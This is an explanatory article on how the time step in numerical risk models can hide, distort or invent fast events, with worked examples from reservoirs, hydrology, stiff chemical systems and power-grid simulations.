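# Time steps in risk models and the fast events they hide

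## What is a time step, and in what ways can it hide a fast event?

A time step is the length of model time between one update of a model's variables and the next. Most computer models of things that change advance in fixed steps. Some climate models use steps of minutes. The models that governments, central banks and researchers use to compare policies or estimate risks usually take longer steps, of a day, a quarter, a year or even ten years.

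Several of the dangers that risk modellers study can happen within a single time step. Share prices can collapse and recover within minutes (a flash crash), depositors can empty a bank in a day, and a coup can be over in hours. An event that begins and ends between two updates may not appear in the results. The length of the step is only one possible reason a model misses such an event, and a shorter step does not always help.

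To build such a model, a modeller first chooses the state variables, the quantities that together describe the system at one moment. Cai (2025), in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*, lists six for DICE, a well-known model of the climate and the world economy: the stock of capital, the carbon in the air and in two layers of ocean, and the temperatures of air and ocean. The modeller then writes down how fast each variable changes. An equation that gives this rate at every instant is a differential equation. A computer cannot visit every instant, so the program uses a difference equation, which gives the next value from the present one. For a savings account with balance S that earns 5 percent a year, paid continuously, the two are:

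dS/dt = 0.05 · S

Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + h · 0.05 · Sₙ

Here h is the time step in years. The second line multiplies the present rate of change by the step's length, which treats the rate as constant over the whole step. *Continuous-Time Methods for Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, Judd and Lontzek, 2012) gives the general form, xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + h · f(xₙ, tₙ), where f is the rate of change. This is the explicit Euler method, the simplest of many. If the account starts with 1,000 euros, the exact balance after ten years is 1,649 euros. Ten one-year steps give 1,629, and a single ten-year step gives 1,500, because interest earns no interest within a step.

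*Mistakes and Misunderstandings* (Breierova, 1998) points out that any change in a simulation takes at least one time step to occur.

### Four intervals

Modellers use words like "period" and "resolution" for four different intervals, which need not have the same length.

The time step sets how closely the program follows its equations, while the saving interval sets how often it writes a result to the output. According to its manual, Vensim, a program for simulations of this kind, has separate settings for the two and requires only that the step be no longer than the saving interval. An R function for such models, described on RDocumentation, has a default step of 0.01 time units and saves a value every 0.1, so the user never sees nine out of ten computed values, and a spike can be computed without appearing on the chart.

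The observation interval is the real time between two measurements in the data, or the time over which one measurement is averaged. In *Continuous Time, Period Analysis and Chaos from an Empirical Perspective*, Asada, Flaschel and colleagues (2007) complain that economists routinely mistake it for the time step. Economic activity goes on every day, but aggregate figures such as consumption generally come out once a quarter, so most empirical models advance by a quarter. Asada and colleagues would advance such a model by between a day and a week, however often the figures are published.

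Finally, the decision interval is how often the people in the model can change course. Cai and colleagues object to ten-year steps partly because nobody would accept a policy that takes a decade to respond to a shock. A weekly step has the opposite problem if the model allows a new decision at every step, because few governments revise a carbon tax every week. Mancy, Brock and Kao (2017), in *An Integrated Framework for Process-Driven Model Construction in Disease Ecology*, suggest a sensible solution for epidemic models. If the real process is continuous, they would often run the model in continuous time, add up its output afterwards to match the data, and time the interventions according to what people can actually carry out.

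In practice, one number often does several of these jobs. *Covasim* (Kerr, Stuart and colleagues, 2021) describes an epidemic model that by default updates each simulated person, applies interventions and collects results once a day. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, an imaginary planner makes its choices once per step. The Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* for 2026 track the capital of large American banks through nine quarters of an imagined slump, in which the combined capital ratio falls from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent and then rises to 12.7 percent. The test starts from the banks' balance sheets on 31 December 2025, according to the *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications*.

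| Field | Model | Time step | What changes at each step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and economy | DICE | 10 years in the 2007 version, 5 years in the 2016 version | Capital, carbon and temperature; the planner's consumption and emission cuts | Cai |
| Epidemics | Covasim | 1 day | Each person's disease state; interventions | Kerr and colleagues |
| Finance | US bank stress test, 2026 | 1 quarter | Losses, revenues and capital ratios | Federal Reserve |
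| AI and economy | GATE | 1 year | The planner's division of output and of computing power | *GATE* |

If a model's time step is also the interval between decisions, shortening it changes both the accuracy of the calculation and how quickly the decision-maker can react. A different result may then come from either change.

### One flood, three ways to miss it

A risk model can fail to show a fast event because of discretization error, averaging loss, or a missing mechanism. A hypothetical flood can illustrate all three.

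A small earth dam holds back a reservoir, and its crest stands 120 cm above the normal water level. Between two and four o'clock one afternoon, a cloudburst brings in enough water to raise the level by 100 cm an hour. An outlet drains the reservoir, faster when the water is higher, at a quarter of the excess per hour. If L is the height above normal in centimetres, t is the time in hours, and r(t) is the inflow, then

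dL/dt = r(t) − L/4

The exact solution peaks at 157 cm when the rain stops. The water stays above the crest for about an hour and forty minutes, and by the next afternoon the level is within a centimetre of normal.

Suppose the modeller has this equation and a perfect record of the rain, but advances the model in one-day steps from midnight to midnight. It is not raining at midnight, so the program calculates a rate of change of zero and applies it to the next 24 hours. The computed level never changes, despite the storm. This is discretization error, the difference between the exact solution of a continuous-time model and the solution computed with finite steps. A shorter step fixes this. With 15-minute steps, the same program gives a peak of 161 cm.

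Now keep the 15-minute step and take away the good rain record. The weather office publishes only the mean inflow for each day, which for the day of the storm is 8.3 cm an hour. With that input the computed level never rises above 34 cm, well short of the crest. Steps of one second would give practically the same answer, because the two violent hours are no longer in the input. This is averaging loss, what disappears when one figure (a mean, a sum or a last value) replaces all the values within an interval. The cure is an hourly rain record. (The R function that saves one value in ten causes the same loss at the other end, in the output, and there the cure is simply to save more often.)

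Water that runs over an earth dam erodes it. Suppose the dam fails half an hour after the water reaches the crest, and the valley below floods. The equation has terms for rain and the outlet but none for erosion, so even with short steps and hourly rain data, the computed water level rises past the crest and then falls as the water drains through the outlet of an intact dam. Finer data could help an engineer notice the missing mechanism, because a gauge record in which the level falls by metres in minutes is hard to explain with an outlet pipe. But only a new equation can produce the collapse, for instance one in which the breach widens with the depth of the overflow.

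The three failures can occur together. If a modeller halves the step and gets the same curve, a sudden event is still possible. In the flood example, steps of twelve hours put the updates at midnight and noon, when it is not raining, so the computed level stays as flat as it was with steps of a day. Even a step short enough to catch the rain cannot recover detail averaged out of a record or supply a missing equation.

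A shorter time step can't reveal a fast event that the model's equations can't produce. In climate economics, Cai and colleagues ran a continuous-time version of DICE with steps as short as a week, and its paths stayed close to those of the one-year version. The equations contained no abrupt events. Cai writes that a later version, DSICE, had to add a new process to represent events such as the collapse of an ice sheet. This process is an irreversible shift whose probability in each period rises with warming beyond a threshold. Epoch AI's documentation for its GATE model describes a gradual automation of tasks and assumes that AI improves only through more computing power and better algorithms, so the model can't represent a leap with some other cause at any step length.

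### Events that the step creates

A coarse step can also produce events that never happened. If the reservoir's daily update falls at three in the afternoon, in the middle of the cloudburst, the program applies the inflow of 100 cm an hour for 24 hours and puts the water 24 metres above normal. At the next update, it drains water for a full day at the rate that matches this excess, which leaves the level 120 metres below normal.

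Breierova traces the same fault in a model of a company that usually receives orders for 200 widgets a month. Orders rise to 300, and the managers adjust their expectations with a time constant of 0.1 months, about three days. The time step is 0.25 months, the software's default. Expected orders should climb smoothly to 300, but the computed values go to 450, then 75, then 637.5, then −206, and reach −12,675 after three simulated months. Each step multiplies the gap between actual and expected orders by 1 − h/τ, where h is the time step and τ is the adjustment time. Here that factor is −1.5, so the gap changes sign and grows by half at every step. With a step of 0.125 months the factor is −0.25, and expected orders overshoot to 325, dip to 294 and then settle. With a step of 0.0625 months they rise to 300 without overshooting. The Vensim manual gives an example with a factor of −1, in which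 a variable that should settle at 1 alternates between 0 and 2 indefinitely.

Milder artefacts are more dangerous than an obviously impossible result such as minus twelve thousand widgets, because they can pass for discoveries. Asada and colleagues examine a standard model of inflation and unemployment with two variables. In continuous time, the model settles down from any starting point. In a published version with long periods, it becomes chaotic, which means that its path never settles or repeats and that a small change in the starting point can greatly alter the path. An ordinary continuous-time system with two variables cannot be chaotic, so the chaos comes from the length of the period, and shorter steps remove it. They appeal to economist Duncan Foley's 1975 rule that no substantive conclusion from such a model should depend on how long the period is in real time. Flaschel and Proaño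 (2009), in *The J2 Status of "Chaos" in Period Macroeconomic Models*, start from the same rule.

### Steps that belong to the world

Foley's rule makes sense when the time step approximates a continuous process. But some processes actually advance in rounds, and the length of a round is then a fact about the world.

A discrete time step sometimes has a biological reason, and Mancy and colleagues give examples from disease ecology. A harvest periodically removes every host of a crop disease. Insects that carry an infection may lie dormant through the winter, so that no new infections can arise for part of the year. If cows meet only at milking, it may not matter which of them became infectious first on a given day. In such cases, the modeller should consider the fastest process in the system and choose a step length for which the order of events within the step is unimportant. If the step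 is only an approximation, it has to be very short, and Mancy and colleagues admit that it is usually hard to know how short. In Mancy's earlier work on two competing species, the continuous and discrete models gave different outcomes even when the steps were very short. *Discrete epidemic models with two time scales* takes a stricter position, recommending that modellers derive a discrete-time model from first principles rather than by dividing a continuous model into steps.

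Feedback loops often work in rounds too. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives the example of the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the rise well enough. When AI systems help to build their successors, the length of one round, called the generation time, may be months or years, and a smooth curve can mislead.

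When growth happens in rounds, how badly a differential equation misleads depends on the growth law. Suppose a quantity A starts at 1 and grows at the rate A². As a differential equation, with one round as the unit of time, this gives A = 1/(1 − t), which reaches infinity at t = 1. As a process in rounds, Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ², it gives 2 after the first round, then 6, 42 and 1,806. A stays finite after any number of rounds, and Ord shows that the same holds for every such rule as long as the rounds do not shrink towards zero length. The usual advice to shorten the time step therefore makes this model less accurate, because the differential equation is the approximation and a step shorter than a real round lets gains compound before anyone has made them.

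It is not always obvious which kind of step a system has. Cai and colleagues state that the economy is a continuous-time system. Asada and colleagues quote the economist James Tobin, who thought in 1982 that it took an "extraordinary suspension of disbelief" to imagine markets finding a new equilibrium every microsecond. They reply that prices and output adjust a little each day, and that a model with long periods forces every firm and household to act at the same moment. That seems right for an economy as a whole. A single firm may decide only once a quarter, but different firms decide on different days, so the total changes on each of those days.

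## How much error does a coarse step add to a smooth process?

When a process changes smoothly, the error from a coarse step follows fairly simple rules. Its size depends as much on the calculation method as on the length of the step.

If a quantity y starts at 1 and grows continuously at 10 percent a year, so that dy/dt = 0.1 · y, its exact value after ten years is e, about 2.718. Over each time step, the exact change in y is the area under the graph of its rate of change, f, between the start and end of the step. A program cannot calculate this area exactly because the rate depends on values of y that it has not yet computed.

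The explicit Euler method uses the starting rate for the whole step, so it replaces the area under the rate curve with a rectangle, which is too small in a growing process. For a quantity that starts at 1 and grows continuously at 10% a year, one ten-year step gives 1 + 10 · 0.1 = 2.0, and ten annual steps give 1.1¹⁰ = 2.594.

The trapezoidal method, also known as Crank-Nicolson, gives the shape a sloping top that joins the rate at the start to the rate at the end. Cai and colleagues write it as

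yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + (h/2) · [f(yₙ, tₙ) + f(yₙ₊₁, tₙ₊₁)]

The unknown next value now stands on both sides, which makes the method implicit: the program has to solve an equation at every step. For growth at 10 percent the solution is short:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ · (1 + 0.05h) / (1 − 0.05h)

One ten-year step gives 1.5/0.5 = 3.0. This is too high because the trapezoid's sloping top lies above the curve of the true rate. Ten annual steps give 2.721.

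| Time step | Euler result | Euler error | Trapezoidal result | Trapezoidal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.000 | −0.718 | 3.000 | +0.282 |
| 5 years | 2.250 | −0.468 | 2.778 | +0.059 |
| 1 year | 2.594 | −0.125 | 2.721 | +0.0023 |
| 6 months | 2.653 | −0.065 | 2.719 | +0.0006 |

Two trapezoidal steps of five years come closer to the exact value than ten annual Euler steps. A trapezoidal step takes more computing because it is implicit. If it takes ten times as much, ten annual trapezoidal steps take as much computing as 100 Euler steps of about five weeks each. Those Euler steps give 2.705, with an error six times that of the trapezoidal steps.

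### Local error, accumulated error and order

The last two rows of the table show a pattern. Halving the step roughly halves Euler's error and cuts the trapezoidal error to a quarter. The reason lies in the Taylor series, which builds the value one step ahead from the present value and its derivatives:

y(t + h) = y + h · y′ + (h²/2) · y″ + (h³/6) · y‴ + …

Euler's method keeps the first two terms of the Taylor series. Its local error, the error that a single step adds when it starts from the correct value, is approximately the largest term it drops, (h²/2) · y″. In the first year of the example this term is 0.005, which matches the difference between Euler's result of 1.100 and the exact value of 1.105.

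The local error shrinks with the square of h, so halving the step quarters the error per step. It also doubles the number of steps, so the accumulated error falls by half. As the online notes *Numerical Errors* explain, errors from earlier steps also carry over into later ones. In a growing process, these errors grow too. Each annual Euler step loses about half a percent of the total, and ten steps lose 4.6 percent. In a process that settles towards an equilibrium, earlier errors tend to fade.

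The order of a method is the power of the step length h to which its accumulated error is proportional. Euler's method is first order. The trapezoidal method also gets the y″ term right, so its local error is proportional to h³ and its accumulated error to h², which makes it second order. These rules hold only when the steps are already fairly short. Going from one ten-year Euler step to two five-year steps reduces the error by about a third, rather than the half expected of a first-order method. The rules also require the rate to vary smoothly within each step. In a model with daily steps, a cloudburst that starts at two in the afternoon breaks that condition.

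### Estimating the error without knowing the answer

In a real model nobody knows the exact solution, but a modeller who knows the order of the method can estimate the error from two runs with different time steps.

Halving the step in an Euler run should roughly halve the final error, so the difference between the two results is an estimate of the error that remains in the finer run. In the growth example, annual steps give 2.594 and six-month steps give 2.653. The difference is 0.060, and the true error in the six-month run is 0.065.

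The modeller can also add the difference to the finer result, which gives 2.713, much more accurate than either run. This is Richardson extrapolation, which Lewis Fry Richardson and J. A. Gaunt set out in 1927. With a second-order method the two errors are E and E/4, so the correction is a third of the difference. This correction gives 2.71828 from the annual and six-month trapezoidal runs, which is correct to five decimal places.

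Cai and colleagues use a version with three runs to check that their solutions of DICE converge as the step shrinks. If A(h) is the result with step h, the formula is

(8 · A(h/4) − 6 · A(h/2) + A(h)) / 3

The weights cancel the parts of the error proportional to h and h². Euler runs of the growth example with steps of twelve, six and three months are all too low by at least 0.03. Combined with these weights, they give 2.7182, compared with the exact value of 2.7183.

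The estimate is reliable only if the error shrinks at the rate the method's order predicts. A modeller using the ten-year and five-year Euler runs would estimate the remaining error at 0.25, about half its true size. A third run, with the step halved again, can test this because the difference between successive runs should halve for a first-order method and shrink to a quarter for a second-order one. But if every run misses the event, as the 24-hour and 12-hour runs of the reservoir model did, the estimated error is zero.

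### Oscillation and chaos from a smooth equation

In the growth example, a coarse step gives the wrong number but still produces the right kind of curve. In a process that limits its own growth, a coarse step can also produce the wrong kind of curve.

The logistic equation describes growth that slows down near a ceiling, such as that of fish in a lake with a fixed supply of food:

dx/dt = r · x · (1 − x)

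Here x is the population as a share of the ceiling, and r is the growth rate while the population is small. A population that starts below the ceiling follows an S-shaped curve towards it and never passes it. The Euler version is

xₙ₊₁ = xₙ + rh · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

Its behaviour depends on the product rh. Near the ceiling, each step multiplies the remaining gap by about 1 − rh, a factor much like the one that took the widget company's expected orders to minus twelve thousand. If rh is below 1, the gap closes smoothly. Between 1 and 2, the population overshoots by less each time and settles. Above 2, it keeps oscillating. At 2.2, for instance, it ends up alternating between 75 and 116 percent of the ceiling. From about 2.45, the cycle takes four steps to repeat, then eight, then sixteen, with each doubling needing a smaller increase in rh than the last, until the path turns chaotic near 2.57.

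A fairly ordinary growth rate is enough to get there if the steps are long. At 28 percent a year with ten-year steps, rh is 2.8. The calculation below starts from 10 percent of the ceiling.

| Year | Exact solution | Euler, 10-year steps | Trapezoidal, 10-year steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 57% |
| 20 | 97% | 99% | 96% |
| 30 | 100% | 102% | 101% |
| 60 | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 80 | 100% | 66% | 100% |
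| 90 | 100% | 129% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 25% | 100% |

The Euler run looks plausible for the first few decades. Then the swings widen, and in the tenth decade the fish population falls by four-fifths, even though the model includes no disease, fishing or bad years. Using annual steps removes the crash, as does using the trapezoidal method at the original step size.

*A physical picture of the time step problem*, a tutorial on a South African government website, describes the same overshoot in a model of a lake divided into cells. If a step moves more than half the difference in level between two cells, the water sloshes back at the next step, and if it moves more than the whole difference, the model "explodes".

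### Fixed steps in river models

Hydrologists have found such errors in the kind of model that flood forecasters use. A conceptual hydrological model treats a river basin as a few connected stores of water, such as the upper and lower soil. Rain fills the stores, and evaporation, drainage and runoff empty them at rates that depend on how full they are. Many parameters, such as the amount of water the upper soil can hold, are hard to measure across a whole basin. Modellers therefore calibrate the model by adjusting the parameters until the computed streamflow matches the record.

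Kavetski and Clark (2010), in *Ancient numerical daemons of conceptual hydrological modeling*, tested eight time-stepping methods on six hydrological models, using daily data from one basin in New Zealand and twelve in the United States. They changed only the method of solving each model's equations. Their near-exact reference was an adaptive method, which calculates each step in two ways and divides it into shorter steps if the results differ by more than a set tolerance.

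After calibration, all the methods compared reproduced the streamflow of the New Zealand basin about equally well, but with very different parameters. In one model, calibration using explicit Euler with daily steps gave an upper soil capacity of about 50 mm of water, give or take 10. Calibration using a near-exact solution of the same equations gave about 500 mm, give or take 50. The parameter values fitted with explicit Euler had offset its numerical error. Explicit Euler also made calibration harder. In the same model, fewer than 5 percent of searches from random starting points came close to the best fit with explicit Euler, compared with 70 percent with an implicit method.

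Such a cancellation can fail when the weather changes. Kavetski and Clark ran the calibrated models on years they had held back, which included a large storm on the French Broad River in 1973. None of the versions matched the observed flow, which hydrologists express as a depth of water over the whole basin, but explicit Euler added an error of 5 mm a day and implicit Euler added 0.1 mm. Implicit Euler is also a first-order method, and it took the same daily steps. It uses only the rate at the end of the step, and in the growth example it does slightly worse than explicit Euler, giving 2.868 after ten annual steps. It does better in a storm because it is stable, so it does not overshoot when a store fills and drains within a day. The differences were smaller on the Guadalupe, the driest of the American basins, where explicit Euler sometimes did better by luck.

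In the first part of the same study, Clark and Kavetski (2010) found that errors from fixed explicit steps were often far larger than errors from the models' simplifications of nature. Shorter fixed steps reduced these errors but required much more computation. In some cases, an adaptive method that started from daily steps was at least as accurate as fixed steps of 15 minutes and nearly ten times more efficient. Kavetski, Fenicia and Clark later fitted four models to a basin in Luxembourg at time scales from 30 minutes to three days. With unreliable time stepping, the fitted parameters showed large false trends as the time scale changed.

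A coarse step adds more error in heavy rain. La Follette, Teuling and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical daemons of hydrological models are summoned by extreme precipitation*, ran five models on artificial storms ranging from 1 to 120 percent of world-record rainfall. They compared each method with a near-exact solution, so the errors they report are purely numerical. With daily explicit Euler steps, the median error was over 4 percent of the mean flow in a five-day storm of about 100 mm, and over 30 percent in one of about 1,000 mm. Errors in measuring rain and river flow can be just as large, but they are much harder to remove.

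Using a higher-order method did not reliably reduce the error. The explicit Heun method uses an Euler step to estimate the next value, then averages the rates at the start and at that estimate, which makes it second order. With fixed daily steps, it was more accurate than Euler in light rain but not in the heaviest storms. Adaptive methods did best, and the adaptive version of Heun gave the best balance between accuracy and amount of computation in 85 percent of cases. Yet eight of the twelve popular hydrological programs that La Follette and colleagues reviewed offered only fixed steps.

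Better numerical methods do not always change the forecast much. In *When ancient numerical demons meet physics-informed machine learning*, Song, Knoben and colleagues (2024) changed the solver in a model of 671 American basins in which a neural network sets the parameters. The older version took explicit daily steps and updated its water stores one after another, while the new version used an implicit method that solves for all the stores together. On a common measure of fit, where 1 is perfect, the median score rose from 0.73 to 0.75. The typical error at peak flow fell from 2.56 to 2.47 mm a day, and the error at low flows fell by about a third. The solver may not account for all of these gains, because the new version also let one more soil parameter vary from day to day. The difference may be small because the network, trained on 15 years of streamflow, had already learned parameters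 that compensated for much of the older method's error.

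## What is a stiff system, and when does its solver step over a real instability?

A stiff system combines very fast processes with very slow ones, and a fast process that has already died away still forces an explicit method to take short steps. Implicit methods remove this restriction, and programs for chemical reactions, electronic circuits and power grids rely on them. With long steps, however, some implicit methods also damp real growth, so an unstable system looks stable in the results.

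### A day and a decade

Suppose a chemical spills into a lake. The water and the mud on the lake bed reach a balance within about a day, while the mud loses the chemical over about a decade. Let M be the amount in the mud as a share of its starting value, W the concentration in the water, scaled so that W equals M when the two are in balance, and t the time in days:

dM/dt = −M/3650

dW/dt = −(W − M)

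At the start, M is 1 and W is 10. The excess in the water, W − M, shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every day and is almost gone after two weeks. From then on, the level in the water stays close to the level in the mud, and both fall by about 0.03 percent a day.

Shampine and Gear (1979), in *A User's View of Solving Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations*, calculate the longest step that accuracy allows in such a case. With explicit Euler, a modeller who accepts a local error of ε per step can take steps of h = √(2ε/|W″|). With ε = 0.001, the step is 21 minutes just after the spill and 163 days once the excess has gone.

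Stability sets a much tighter limit on the step. Explicit Euler multiplies the excess by 1 − h at every step, where h is the step length in days, so the excess shrinks only if h is below 2. In general, the step must stay below twice the shortest decay time in the system. With 30-day steps the factor is −29. Even if the run starts years after the spill, with water and mud in perfect balance, a rounding error in the sixteenth decimal place outgrows the whole concentration within eleven steps. If they were stable, 30-day steps would give the amount in the mud after ten years to within half a percent. Stability therefore requires more than 1,800 steps to cover the ten years, when about 120 would be accurate enough.

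The largest stable time step can be far shorter than the process being simulated. *Explicit Integration of Extremely-Stiff Reaction Networks* (2011) examines a cycle of nuclear reactions that turns hydrogen into helium in stars over millions of years. For one set of stellar conditions, explicit Euler becomes unstable when the step exceeds 285.7 seconds.

On a stiff system, an adaptive program usually becomes very slow instead of blowing up. Shampine and Gear explain that growing errors raise the program's estimate of its local error, so it shortens the step.

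### What counts as stiff

Spijker (1996) complains in *Stiffness in numerical initial-value problems* that different authors have used the word "stiff" with quite different meanings. One common measure is the stiffness ratio, which Tzounas, Dassios and Milano (2022) define in *Small-Signal Stability Analysis of Numerical Integration Methods* as the fastest decay rate divided by the slowest. The ratio is 3,650 for the lake. In modern power grids, ratios of this kind can exceed a million, according to La Seta, Wiest and Riege (2026) in *BDF2-Based Integration for Electromagnetic Transients Simulation in Modern Power Systems*.

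Shampine and Gear call a problem stiff only if no part of it grows quickly, at least one part decays very quickly, and the solution changes slowly, so a high ratio is not enough. By this definition, the lake is not stiff in the first days after the spill, because accuracy requires short steps then anyway. They also describe a laser model in which about 250 energy levels filled one after another. Because some level was always filling, programs designed for stiff systems were slower than ordinary ones. A risk model with a long series of fast events could have the same problem.

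Stiffness also depends on how nearby solutions behave. If a modeller replaced the equation for W with a formula that gave its rate of change from the date alone, the exact solution could stay the same, but the problem would no longer be stiff. An error in W would then persist, whereas in the original equation the mud pulls W back.

### Why implicit methods allow long steps

The lecture notes *Numerical Methods for Stiff Ordinary Differential Equations* trace the term "stiff" to Curtiss and Hirschfelder, who found in 1952 that explicit methods failed on equations for certain chemical reactions. The fast components reached equilibrium almost at once, while the slow ones hardly changed.

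Dahlquist (1963), in *A Special Stability Problem for Linear Multistep Methods*, looked for methods whose step could depend on the slow part alone. His test equation is dx/dt = qx, where q is any real or complex number with a negative real part, so the test covers only solutions that decay, with oscillations if q is complex. He called a method A-stable if the computed solution also decays for every such q and every step length. He studied linear multistep methods, which combine values and rates from one or more steps and include both Euler methods and the trapezoidal method. He proved that no explicit method of this family is A-stable, that A-stable ones are at most second order, and that the trapezoidal method is the most accurate of those.

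The implicit Euler method from the river models usually goes by the name backward Euler in this field:

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h · f(yₙ₊₁, tₙ₊₁)

If the excess in the lake decays at a rate k, backward Euler multiplies it by 1/(1 + hk) at each step of length h. This factor is below 1 for any step length. With k at 1 per day and 30-day steps, it is 1/31, so an excess of 9 falls to 0.29 after one step and 0.009 after two. The true excess is practically zero after the first step, so the early values are too high, but the error soon disappears. Even though each step takes more computing, Shampine and Gear estimate that the total falls by orders of magnitude on typical stiff problems.

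The trapezoidal method is also stable here, but it multiplies the water's excess by −0.875 at each step, so the excess would still be swinging by about 1.8 after a year. La Seta and colleagues show similar false oscillations in simulations of circuit breakers. Backward Euler avoids them because its factor goes to zero as the step gets longer, a property engineers call stiff decay.

### When an explosion looks calm

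Now consider a chemical reactor in which the cooling exactly balances the heat of the reaction. If the reactor gets slightly too warm, the reaction speeds up and releases more heat. For small deviations, the excess temperature E grows according to

dE/dt = λ · E

with λ equal to 1 per minute. A reactor that starts 1 degree too warm is 20 degrees too warm after three minutes. If the equation continued to hold, the excess after ten minutes would be e¹⁰, or about 22,000 degrees.

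Backward Euler multiplies the excess by 1/(1 − hλ) at each step. With a ten-minute step, the factor is 1/(1 − 10), or −0.11. In the output, the reactor is 0.11 degrees too cool after ten minutes and 0.01 degrees too warm after twenty, so it appears to be settling into balance.

The program's arithmetic is correct. At −0.11 degrees the equation gives a rate of −0.11 degrees a minute, or −1.11 degrees over ten minutes, and 1 − 1.11 is −0.11. This value satisfies the backward Euler equation exactly, but the real reactor never comes near it.

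The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies a growing deviation in one step.

| hλ | Exact | Explicit Euler | Trapezoidal | Backward Euler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 1.100 | 1.105 | 1.111 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 4.48 | 2.50 | 7.00 | −2.00 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 4.00 | −5.00 | −0.50 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 11.0 | −1.50 | −0.11 |

Explicit Euler and the trapezoidal method give very inaccurate numbers in the bottom rows, but the deviation still grows. With backward Euler, it shrinks whenever hλ exceeds 2. Tzounas and colleagues propose measuring this distortion by converting the computed factor back into a rate and comparing it with the true one. For the reactor, backward Euler turns a true growth rate of 1 per minute into a decay rate of 0.22 per minute.

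When the true solution grows, the computed one should grow too, and only a short enough step produces that growth. Usually, an unstable computation is instead a sign that the step is too long. *The Einstein-Boltzmann equations revisited* (2016), a study of equations from cosmology, notes that for a growing solution, backward Euler and two related higher-order methods are stable only above a minimum step length.

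In 1974, Bengt Lindberg published a warning titled *On a dangerous property of methods for stiff differential equations*. The paper is still among the references of *lindberg_ode*, a test program that solves four very stiff equations. Shampine and Gear repeated the warning in 1979, writing that a program can return reasonable-looking numbers that are far from the solution. One of the causes they listed was a formula that is "stable for unstable problems".

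### Growing oscillations in power grids

Oscillations are even easier to lose. In 2024, Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri, in *Analysis of Backward Euler Method in Presence of Saturation Nonlinearity and Applications*, gave the condition for avoiding false stability:

h < 2 · Re(λ) / |λ|²

For an oscillation, λ is a complex number. Its real part, Re(λ), is the growth rate, its imaginary part gives the frequency, and |λ| is its size. Take an oscillation that repeats about once a second and grows at 10 percent a second, so that λ is 0.1 + 6i. The solver reproduces this growth only if the step is shorter than 0.0056 seconds, which means almost 190 steps per cycle. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the plotted curve would look smooth, but the oscillation would shrink by 8 percent a second. Slower growth requires an even shorter step, because Re(λ) is smaller while the frequency keeps |λ| large.

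*Simplified time-domain simulation of detailed long-term dynamic models* (Fabozzi and Van Cutsem, 2009) tested backward Euler with steps of up to one second on a small model grid in which one of two parallel lines fails. The reference was the trapezoidal method with much shorter, adaptive steps. In the first test, a slow fall in voltage, the two methods gave almost indistinguishable results. Backward Euler needed 440 rounds of equation-solving, and the reference needed 8,115. Backward Euler also reproduced two fast collapses, in which a generator fell out of step with the grid and a motor stalled.

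In another test, Fabozzi and Van Cutsem raised the gain of a generator's voltage regulator. After the line failed, the voltage swung more and more widely. Backward Euler left out the swings and gave a voltage close to the unstable equilibrium. They call this error hyper-stability.

The test results probably differed because of whether the fast parts still had an equilibrium. In the generator and motor collapses, a simplified simulation that assumed the fast parts were always in equilibrium broke down before the end, which suggests that no equilibrium was left for backward Euler to settle on. In the voltage regulator test, an equilibrium still existed, but the real grid could not stay there.

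A shorter step or a switch to the trapezoidal method would bring the swings back. But Fabozzi and Van Cutsem's program could not detect an emerging oscillation, so an engineer would have to make the change after every serious fault and might lose most of the time saved. In *An Approach for Fast Cascading Failure Simulation in Dynamic Models of Power Systems*, Gharebaghi, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2022) instead let backward Euler run to the equilibrium and then calculated the growth rates of small deviations around it. If an oscillation would grow, their program identifies the generators involved and applies the protective measures that the detailed simulation would have triggered. On test grids that included a 2,383-node model of the Polish network, their method closely matched the trapezoidal results and was roughly 10 to 35 times faster.

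Some variables have physical limits, such as how far a valve can open. Gangopadhyay and Chaudhuri show that once a growing variable in a simple one-variable system has hit such a limit, backward Euler follows the growth even with long steps. With two variables, they also found the opposite error, in which backward Euler produces an instability that the real system doesn't have.

### Two years of calm and a five-minute jump

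The usual test case for long calm phases and sudden jumps is the van der Pol oscillator, which the Dutch physicist Balthasar van der Pol studied in the 1920s as a model of electrical circuits with vacuum tubes:

d²x/dt² − μ · (1 − x²) · dx/dt + x = 0

The middle term pushes x outward when x is between −1 and 1 and resists its motion outside that range. If μ is large, x creeps from 2 down to 1, jumps to about −2, creeps up to −1 and jumps back.

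With μ = 1,000 and time in days, each slow phase lasts about 807 days, or 2.2 years. Most of the jump, from 0.5 to −1.9, takes about five minutes. Near x = 2, small deviations from the slow path decay at a rate of 3,000 per day, so explicit Euler needs steps of less than a minute there, even though x takes years to change by 1. Shampine and Gear point out that the equation is not stiff during the jumps, when the solution itself changes quickly.

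General-purpose programs handle this with adaptive step control, as do the most accurate river models. Shampine (2004), in *Error Estimation and Control for ODEs*, contrasts this method with the constant steps of early programs. An adaptive program shortens a step if its estimated error is too large, and lengthens the next step if the estimate is well below the tolerance.

During the slow phase, backward Euler can take steps of several weeks with a tolerance of 0.001. As x approaches 1, its path bends more sharply, so the estimated error rises and the program repeatedly cuts the step, down to a few seconds in the middle of the jump. Once x has settled near −2, the steps lengthen again. The modeller doesn't have to know when the jump will come.

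### Jumps that adaptive steps still miss

Adaptive control works on the van der Pol oscillator because the jump arises from the system's own state, and the path curves beforehand. A disturbance from outside may come without any such change. In the reservoir model, nothing changes before the cloudburst. After a dry month the program may be taking steps of several days, and if it evaluates the inflow only before and after the storm, the estimated error is zero and the program accepts the step. Shampine and Gear list this among the ways to get a plausible but wrong answer.

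A maximum step length reduces this risk. If the modeller knows when the disturbance will come, the program can also stop at that time and restart with a short step. An air pollution model can do this at sunrise and sunset, when some chemicals react extremely fast. For power grids, La Seta and colleagues suggest forcing short steps right after a switch opens or a fault occurs.

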